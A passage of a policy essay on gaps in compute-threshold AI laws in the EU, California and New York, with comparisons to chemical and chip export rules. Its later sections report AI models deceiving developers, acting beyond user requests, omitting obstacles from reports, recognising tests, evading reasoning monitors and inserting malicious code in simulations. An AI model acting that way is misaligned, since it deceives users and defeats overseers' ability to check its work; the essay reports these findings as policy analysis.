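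The Commission admits in its guidelines that distillation, compression and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it reads "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run, and anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, stresses that the provider's own changes never create a new model.

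For a developer's own fine-tuned versions, this makes the first premise look false. A company that fine-tunes its covered model keeps all its existing duties, whereas a company that replaced PFOS with a shorter molecule got a new, unrestricted substance. The drawback of the broad reading is that the variant isn't a new model, so it doesn't trigger a new notification, and the provider largely decides how thoroughly to test it. The guidelines call for continuous assessment, with fuller checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The EU's Code of Practice also permits lighter treatment of models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

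Distilled models are harder to classify. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it unclear where one model ends and another begins, which suggests that a distilled version stays within the original's lifecycle. A smaller model with its own pretraining run, though, is plausibly a new model with its own compute total. The provider can then leave out the compute that trained the original model, but it has to include the compute used to generate any private training data, including samples it later discarded. If the provider starts from existing weights, or merges several sets of them, it also has to include the compute that trained those weights.

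#### When someone else makes the change

When an outside company modifies a model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original had systemic risk and the modification exceeds this threshold, the new model also counts as having systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission.

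An outside company could use up to 10²⁶ FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still not meet the one-third criterion. That modification could use ten times the compute that creates a presumption of systemic risk for a model trained from scratch. The Commission chose a relative threshold because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. It expects few current modifications to qualify, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

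An exception applies if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute. The threshold for a model with systemic risk then drops to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For the model in the example, that is a thirtieth of the usual threshold, so if a developer keeps its training compute secret, its customers can come under the rules after using much less compute.

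The indicator also misses the change that worries many safety researchers most, which is fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. This takes very little compute but could make a large difference to systemic risk. The Commission could still apply the underlying test of significant change, since the one-third figure is only indicative. How it would do so is unclear, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticizes the guidelines for not being specific about what makes a change significant. For modifications below the threshold, responsibility mostly stays with the original provider, and the Commission seems to expect that provider to foresee their effects. That is a lot to expect of a provider that has published its weights and can't see what others do with them.

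### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general and adaptable model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

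The duties are mostly about disclosure. Before or when a developer releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. If the developer and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million, it must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. These larger developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing such risks.

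SB 53 doesn't require any particular test or forbid the release of a dangerous model. This limits the comparison with chemicals, where a company could keep selling by switching from a banned substance to an unlisted one. A developer whose variant falls outside SB 53 avoids some paperwork and public scrutiny, which may not be reason enough to redesign a model.

It is less clear in California than in Europe whether the rules cover companies that modify someone else's model. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the definition. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model has not used that much in any ordinary sense, but the model's total includes the original training run, whoever paid for it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier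 models to check whether the almost identical New York law covers them.

New York's first RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was broader. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute to train, as well as models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that the law defined distillation as a way to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The distillation provision was a narrow form of class regulation because it applied to any model made this way from a covered model, including models that nobody had built yet.

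On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that removed the distillation clause, the $100 million test, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model using the same compute threshold as California's SB 53 and treats later training the same way. Like SB 53, it requires a report for a substantially modified version and does not mention distillation.

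Cooley presents most of the amendments as a move towards California's law, so they are poor evidence that legislators thought distilled models were safe. But they show that the gap in New York's law is not an oversight, because legislators removed a clause covering models closely related to a covered one to make the two states' laws more consistent.

### What makes the companies test again

Neither state defines "substantially modified". SB 53 instead requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. Companies' internal rules on retesting therefore help determine what the law covers. A large developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can rewrite the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

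The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model met this test if its effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation, had increased fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements by time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy around risk reports that it publishes every three to six months.

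Google DeepMind set similar intervals in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, when it aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By September 2025 it had dropped these numbers. It would instead assess a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if it judged that they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

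OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is the most explicit about model variants. It covers new frontier models that the company plans to release and agents that substantially advance what its systems can do. It also covers an existing model when a change in how the company offers it, such as publishing its weights, makes the earlier assessment inapplicable. It covers incremental updates and distilled models only if they show an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

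These triggers are better than raw compute in one respect, because they respond to measured ability or to the passage of time. But most apply only when ability increases. A distilled model that equals its parent, or falls slightly short, doesn't trigger a full assessment, even though it may be cheaper to run and easier to copy. The company may be right to leave it out if the parent's results carry over, but the variant still clearly faces lighter checks, which is what matters for the premise. Testing a model only after it proves more capable is also somewhat circular, since the company needs some test to find that out. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by requiring a less extensive preliminary assessment first.

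### Four ways to need less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that let developers keep or increase a model's ability while using less of the compute that laws count. The American half of their analysis concerns Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but their technical argument still applies to later laws with similar compute thresholds. They warn that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings.

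#### Fine-tuning

A developer could train a model to just below a threshold, then continue training it and call the second stage fine-tuning. The difficulty is to separate this disguised retraining from ordinary fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1% of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos look for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference to the model's test loss, its error when predicting text it has not seen. A change of 2% is about the smallest that stands out from random variation. They assume that loss falls with compute raised to the power of 0.15, a relationship they take from DeepMind's 2022 study of the Chinchilla model. The required increase in compute is then:

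0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. They propose that laws should count only fine-tuning above this level. By the same formula, using the EU's full one-third allowance would reduce the loss by about 4%, twice the smallest detectable change. An outside company could make a measurably better model and remain under the Commission's threshold.

However, the 15% figure is a weak guide to danger. The formula treats fine-tuning as more of the same general training, but fine-tuning is usually valuable because it concentrates on a particular skill. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks using between 0.1% and 1% of the pretraining compute.

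#### Reuse

Reuse means training a new model with help from an old one. One form is distillation, where the old model is the "teacher" and the new one the "student". A related method, kickstarting, lets the student surpass the teacher. Reincarnation, from reinforcement learning, uses a previously trained agent to speed up the training of the next. These methods can reduce the compute needed by an estimated factor of up to about ten.

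The evidence for that tenfold estimate is mixed, so it is best treated as an upper estimate. A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to beat it. For language models, Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, which learned from the models behind ChatGPT with about a tenth of the compute, and others that are several times smaller than their teachers. However, a smaller student may not have all of its teacher's abilities. In a more direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

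The method also lets a developer train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the distilled version. Pistillo and Villalobos call the unreleased model an "incognito" teacher. SB 53 partly covers this case, because training such a model makes a company a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. The company's framework must also cover risks from internal use. But if the distilled version stays under 10²⁶ operations, it is not a frontier model, so the duty to publish a report doesn't apply to it. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product. That might cover an incognito teacher, although the Commission's guidelines don't discuss the case.

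#### Expansion

A developer can also add new parameters to a trained model and then train the enlarged model. It learns faster than a model trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Published training savings range from 20% to 76%, depending on the method and the model. The highest figure comes from an image model, and the same technique saved 39% on one language model and 60% on another.

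Expansion could defeat a threshold in two ways. First, if the law counted each stage of training separately, both stages could stay below the threshold while their sum exceeded it. The EU's cumulative count closes this gap, and SB 53's reference to material modifications probably does too. Second, the total may be below the threshold even though the model performs like one whose training exceeded it. None of the three laws closes this second gap.

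#### Extra computation at use

Finally, an operator can spend more computation on each request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. The benefit then levels off for most tasks, but in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

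They doubt that many developers would use this to avoid regulation, since it would make every request much more expensive. That reasoning works well for a mass-market chatbot, but it is less convincing for someone who needs only a handful of very good answers, such as an attacker looking for one flaw in one network. The coding figures are also the most relevant to cyberattacks.

| Technique | Estimated effect | EU AI Act | California and New York |
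|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15% more compute gives a detectable gain | Counts it, but usually exempts outside modifiers below one third | Count it |
| Reuse by distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Leaves out the teacher's training | Do not mention it |
| Expansion | 20% to 76% less training compute | Counts both stages, ignores the saving | Probably count both stages, ignore the saving |
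| Extra computation at use | About 100 times less training compute, more for mathematics and code | Does not count it | Do not count it |

### A worked example

Suppose a model would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train from scratch. That is thirty times the EU threshold and three times the American ones, so all three laws would cover it. If a developer instead distils an equally capable model from an existing frontier model and gets the full tenfold reduction in compute, the total is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

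The new model's training compute is still three times the EU threshold, so the AI Act presumes that it has systemic risk. But it is below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it is no longer a frontier model there, and from January the same will be true in New York. New York's original law would have covered it. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of training at 10²⁶ FLOP at around $100 million, which suggests about $30 million for this model, six times the original law's cost threshold for distillation.

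The result depends heavily on the size of the saving. The developer has to cut its compute by more than a factor of three to get under the American thresholds, so a 60% saving would not be enough. The table below applies the different estimates to the same model.

| How the developer reaches the same ability | Training compute (FLOP) | EU presumption | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
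| Distillation with a 60% saving | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Expansion with a 76% saving | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Reuse with a tenfold saving | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Extra computation at use, with a hundredfold saving | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Whether California's SB 53 covers a model also depends on what the developer copies. If the developer further trains a frontier model's weights, the compute from the original training run counts toward the total, so the resulting model stays covered. If the developer instead trains a separate model on the frontier model's answers, SB 53 doesn't clearly count the earlier compute. The law could therefore treat two models with similar abilities differently because of how their developers transferred those abilities.

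The EU's lower threshold leaves more room for error, but models can still escape it in a similar way. With a tenfold saving, a model that would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch could be made with 9 × 10²⁴, just below the level at which the presumption applies. The Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it.

### Filters, updates and the moving frontier

Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that they are only a first filter. A crude measure can be useful if it identifies, with little effort, the few models that need closer review and another check catches the ones it misses. Pistillo and Villalobos broadly agree, and want to repair thresholds rather than abolish them.

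This is a fair defence of the EU's system in principle, because the power to designate smaller models is the second filter. In practice, the Commission has been slow to develop it. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document listed the criteria for designating models among the Commission's lower-priority rules. California has no power to designate smaller models. Its legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and said that further legislation might then be necessary.

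Another reply is that lawmakers can update the thresholds. The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Either process could take less than the five years that the EU needs on average to restrict a single PFAS. But a faster process may not lead to faster updates. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that the Commission was planning to update its threshold. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the Commission had still not committed to doing so, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months.

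The third reply is that some texts already deal with variants. This is true of fine-tuning, where both the EU and California have gone beyond the order that Pistillo and Villalobos criticised. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to go further. Its category for derivatives of covered models included unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. An earlier draft would have covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained on 10²⁶ operations. Such a clause accounts directly for improvements in training because it sets the standard by performance. But it loses some of the simplicity that made compute attractive, because the developer has to predict benchmark scores.

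Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to account for reuse. A law could cover every student model whose teacher model exceeded the threshold, or it could divide the threshold by ten for models that rely on reuse. Both require regulators to know how a developer trained its model. That may be feasible when a company distils its own system, but much harder when the training data is text from the open web, some of it generated by other models. The Commission leaves public synthetic data out of its compute count because developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public text. Dividing the threshold would also cover more developers, although at the end of 2024 fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP.

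Updating the definitions could even widen the gap. According to MLex, France and Germany wanted the EU threshold raised to reduce the burden on local companies. The threshold, set in 2023, now covers many models that are nowhere near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. But a higher threshold would also exclude more models that reached the same ability with less compute. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has a similar effect, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects the standard to rise as they improve. California's annual review is also meant to keep its definition focused on frontier models. A distilled model that matches last year's best system could therefore fall outside the class, even if it can help with a cyberattack as much as its parent model could when regulators first worried about it.

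## Whether AI companies have used the gaps

The second premise of the case for class rules is that makers can produce close variants cheaply and have reason to. AI companies can do so with distillation and other techniques that save training compute, but this does not show whether they have made variants, or relabelled existing models, to escape a rule.

A charge of evasion consists of four claims: that the maker knew about the rule, that it changed the product's design or label because of the rule, that the changed product kept the hazard that led to the rule, and that the product faced a lighter check because of the change.

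The second part is usually the hardest to show, because most product changes also have ordinary commercial reasons. The best evidence is a statement by the company, an internal document, or a specification that stops just short of a legal limit for no engineering reason. Suspicious timing is weaker evidence. A company can use a gap without dishonesty by redesigning a product openly and lawfully, as DuPont did when it replaced PFOA with GenX, but the rule may still fail to control the hazard.

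### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest case in the AI industry is about hardware. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse them. The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to have a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

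312 × 16 = 4,992

Its links to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it narrowly met both conditions. The newer H100 met them easily.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control". In 2023 it did the same to the H100 and called the result the H800.

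Slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can work around much of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, one of the best open-weight models at the time, on 2,048 H800s. The A800 and H800 therefore meet all four parts of the standard: Nvidia knew the rule, said the new chip met the rule's test, kept the processing power that worried the government, and no longer needed a licence.

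The Commerce Department closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the condition about links, so any chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because a company could otherwise have split one powerful chip into several small ones with low scores. A chip with a score of 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Exporters could ship a second, lower tier of chips only after notifying the government. For chips about as dense as Nvidia's, this tier started at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density reached 3.2.

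Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a score of 2,368, about 1% below the lower tier, and a density of roughly 2.9.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Under the 2022 conditions | Under the 2023 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
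| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

It is less clear that the H20 still posed the danger the rules were meant to address. It has about 15% of the H100's processing power, too little to be a good chip for training large models, so the second rule achieved much of what the government wanted. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can write an answer, so the H20 is quite a good chip for running models. A government worried only about training could accept this, but it is harder to accept if extra computation when a model is used can replace a good deal of training, as it can in mathematics and coding.

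Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chip companies at a defence forum in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the government did not tell Nvidia until April 2025 that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, needed a licence. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and commitments. The Trump administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

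In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, and its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes a second. By changing its policy, Washington therefore permitted a better chip than the ones it had stopped Nvidia from selling in 2023. Nvidia would not have gained as much by redesigning its chips.

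The first correction was encouragingly fast. The department took a year to close the gap that allowed the A800, whereas the EU takes about five years to restrict a single PFAS. The correction also covered every chip above the new line, including chips that nobody had designed yet, rather than just adding the A800 to a list. But within months, Nvidia had designed its next product to stay under that line.

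### Companies just below the line in other fields

Economists can detect this behaviour without knowing anyone's motives. If a rule starts at a certain size and companies don't adjust to it, the number of companies should change smoothly across the threshold. An excess of companies just below the threshold and a shortage just above it, a pattern economists call bunching, show that some companies are adjusting to the rule.

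In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu (2024) looked for bunching among companies listed on American stock exchanges. Many disclosure and governance rules apply to these companies once their public float, the value of the shares that outsiders hold, passes a threshold such as $75 million. The economists found significant bunching at several thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. From the amount of bunching, they estimated what companies would give up to avoid the rules, and put the total compliance cost at 4.1% of market value for a median company. The finding is relevant to SB 53, whose duties are also mostly about disclosure, because it suggests that companies sometimes rearrange themselves to avoid paperwork.

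Carmakers have also changed their products to qualify for easier rules. Japan once set fuel-economy targets that eased in steps as cars got heavier. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found cars clustered just past the weights at which the target became easier. They estimated that carmakers had added an average of 110 kilograms to about 10% of vehicles. Weight was only a convenient measure for setting the targets, just as training compute is only a convenient measure of dangerous ability.

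Companies sometimes respond to a legal threshold by changing what they report more than what they do. Many French labour laws start at 50 employees, and an unusual number of companies report having 49. When Philippe Askenazy and colleagues at the Institut des politiques publiques, a French research institute, compared these reports with payroll records in 2022, most of the excess disappeared. Many of the companies seem to have miscounted their staff in their own favour rather than stopped hiring.

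Nobody can yet run the same test on frontier models. It needs hundreds of observations near the threshold, and only a few dozen organisations train models of the relevant size. Most frontier companies also keep their training compute secret, as OpenAI has since GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's compute, with wide margins of error, whereas anyone can see how close Nvidia's H20 chip comes to the limit by multiplying two numbers from its specification sheet.

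AI developers also have less to gain than Nvidia did from staying below a threshold. Nvidia could not sell chips above the threshold in a market that had supplied between a fifth and a quarter of its data-centre revenue. A developer can still sell a model above California's threshold, but must publish a report. The chip case is therefore better evidence of how AI developers might behave under a rule that restricted sales than of how they behave now.

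### Two models that OpenAI did not call frontier models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 with a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. In it, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", although it was the company's largest language model. OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.5 did worse on most tests for dangerous capabilities than o1, o3-mini and deep research, three OpenAI systems that work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI removed that description from the card within hours.

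GPT-4.5 did not get the lighter check that is the fourth part of the standard. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and again on the finished model. Given 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. The evaluation group METR had access to an earlier version for a week and estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of around 30 minutes half the time. Apollo Research, another outside group, tested it for scheming. OpenAI's internal safety advisers rated the model a medium risk overall, partly because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

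GPT-4.1 is a better candidate. OpenAI launched it on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and said it beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI had described GPT-4.5 in the same words seven weeks earlier but still published a full system card for it.

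OpenAI expanded on its defence in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said that the model performed on a par with GPT-4o in the company's standard safety evaluations, and OpenAI published its results on the public Safety Evaluations Hub. Heidecke also argued that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting with the model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so it raised different safety questions from a frontier model. This argument is reasonable, because it makes sense to concentrate testing on the strongest model, and OpenAI had released o3 with a system card two days after GPT-4.1. It is also a form of read-across, because it relies partly on the testing of o3.

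No law required a system card in April 2025. OpenAI and other companies had voluntarily committed at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports, but only for models more powerful than the industry frontier at that time. Whether even this voluntary commitment applied could therefore depend on whether the company itself called a model "not frontier".

The release of GPT-4.1 shows that the gap exists, but there is no sign that OpenAI designed the model to avoid a report. It was a cheaper model for programmers, who had an obvious use for one. It is best described as a variant that OpenAI released without the usual safety report, under a label the company chose. There was no system card from which outsiders could tell how much of the hazard it kept. The AI researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave misaligned answers substantially more often than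 GPT-4o did after the same training. This is little evidence of dangerous ability, since it concerns behavior after a particular modification, but it suggests that a model behind the frontier can still have new problems.

### GPT-5's smaller training run

In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, argued that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Until then, each major GPT model had used far more than the one before. Such a drop could look like evasion, because governments were writing compute thresholds into law at the time.

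The commercial explanation is much stronger. GPT-4.5 was slow and very expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. On the day it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers three months later. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found that post-training, particularly teaching models to reason, gave a better return than another huge pretraining run. Applying the same methods to a much larger model would have taken time, and OpenAI had to keep up with competitors. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, which would make little sense if OpenAI were trying to stay under a limit.

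The timing also counts against the idea that OpenAI used a gap in the rules with GPT-5. When the model came out on 7 August 2025, no American law with a compute threshold was in force, and California's governor did not sign SB 53 until the end of September. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had started five days earlier, but GPT-5 was very probably above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI also published a system card for GPT-5 and applied its safeguards for high biological risk to the reasoning version.

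So GPT-5 does not meet the second and fourth parts of the standard. It is still a problem for compute thresholds, because ordinary competition was probably enough to lead OpenAI to build a more capable model with less training compute.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the new law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

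The complaint treated GPT-5.3-Codex as covered by SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards when a model reached high cyber risk, to stop it from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

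OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but said it had no definitive way to measure it.

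The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could establish this, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that a company whose rule is unclear should clarify it before releasing a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

This release comes closest to evasion of those considered here. OpenAI knew the rule because it had written it. It rated the model's hazard higher than that of any of its earlier models and, on the Midas Project's reading, released it with fewer safeguards than the rule required. But there is no proof that OpenAI adopted its interpretation because the model would otherwise have needed the safeguards. It may always have meant the rule that way and drafted it badly. OpenAI published the clarification in its report on the model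 that depended on it, which looks bad but is weak evidence of motive.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public has no ruling on whether OpenAI's reading or its critics' is correct. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company may adopt a safety plan of its choice and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. This freedom gives a developer little reason to evade a limit through redesign, because it can change the limit in its own framework. Nvidia had to build a new chip to get under its limit because the government had set it.

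### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI made the decision itself, based on its own tests.

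This is some evidence against the second premise. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A company that wanted to exploit every gap would have released the model, perhaps under another label. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that leaving such decisions to private companies is negligent, because a competitor in the same position might decide differently.

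OpenAI also said it would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and work on the failings that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, much as chemical companies replaced a withdrawn product with a close relative. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra and published the test results in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rather than in a separate card. The addendum has sections on deceptive interactions with users and on respecting warnings, so OpenAI did test for the kinds of problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The shared version number alone doesn't establish that Terra was derived from the shelved model.

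OpenAI does not seem to have sought a lighter check for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The launch page, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls it "our new frontier model", so OpenAI did not use the label that had spared GPT-4.1 a report. The same day, OpenAI published a full card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with tests for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks and a section on "Blocker Deception". It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, and "High" for AI self-improvement, a first for a model it had released to the public, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

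The retesting was therefore extensive, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the card's highlights, which compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model released to the public before them. The new models did about as well on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is at least close to deception. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

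Similarity to GPT-6 Astra is not very reassuring either. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra already seemed "pretty misaligned", and argues that newer models with a similar score may be less aligned, since tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

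If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra on the base it said it would keep, the model could turn out to be a regrettable substitute without being an attempt at evasion. OpenAI changed the model because it had failed a test, then tested the replacement at length and published results, including some unflattering ones. A direct comparison with the scores that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would show how much safer the replacement was.

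## Whether a test of one model says anything about the next

OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 relied partly on its tests of o3, a stronger OpenAI model. This reasoning works only if one model's results are a good guide to related models. The case for class rules depends on a similar assumption in its third premise, that a close variant keeps the hazard of the original. OpenAI used the assumption to justify less testing, while a supporter of class rules would use it to justify wider limits.

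### How toxicologists use read-across

Read-across means predicting a chemical's hazard from tests of similar chemicals, which saves money and spares laboratory animals. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, allows it for substances whose structures make their properties likely to be similar or to follow a regular pattern. The substances may share a functional group (a cluster of atoms that reacts in a characteristic way), form from the same compounds, or break down into the same compounds. The strength of their properties may also change steadily from one member of the group to the next.

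When a company predicts a substance's effects from data on a similar one, the prediction must cover the same effects as the test it replaces and at least as long an exposure, and it must be good enough to classify the substance or assess its risk. In its *Read-Across Assessment Framework* (2017), ECHA also expects the company to explain why similar structures should lead to similar effects, and to support the explanation with data. The agency has often rejected dossiers that lacked this support. It also considers each property separately. Predictions from PFOA data, for example, would have been right about the persistence of GenX but wrong about its build-up in people.

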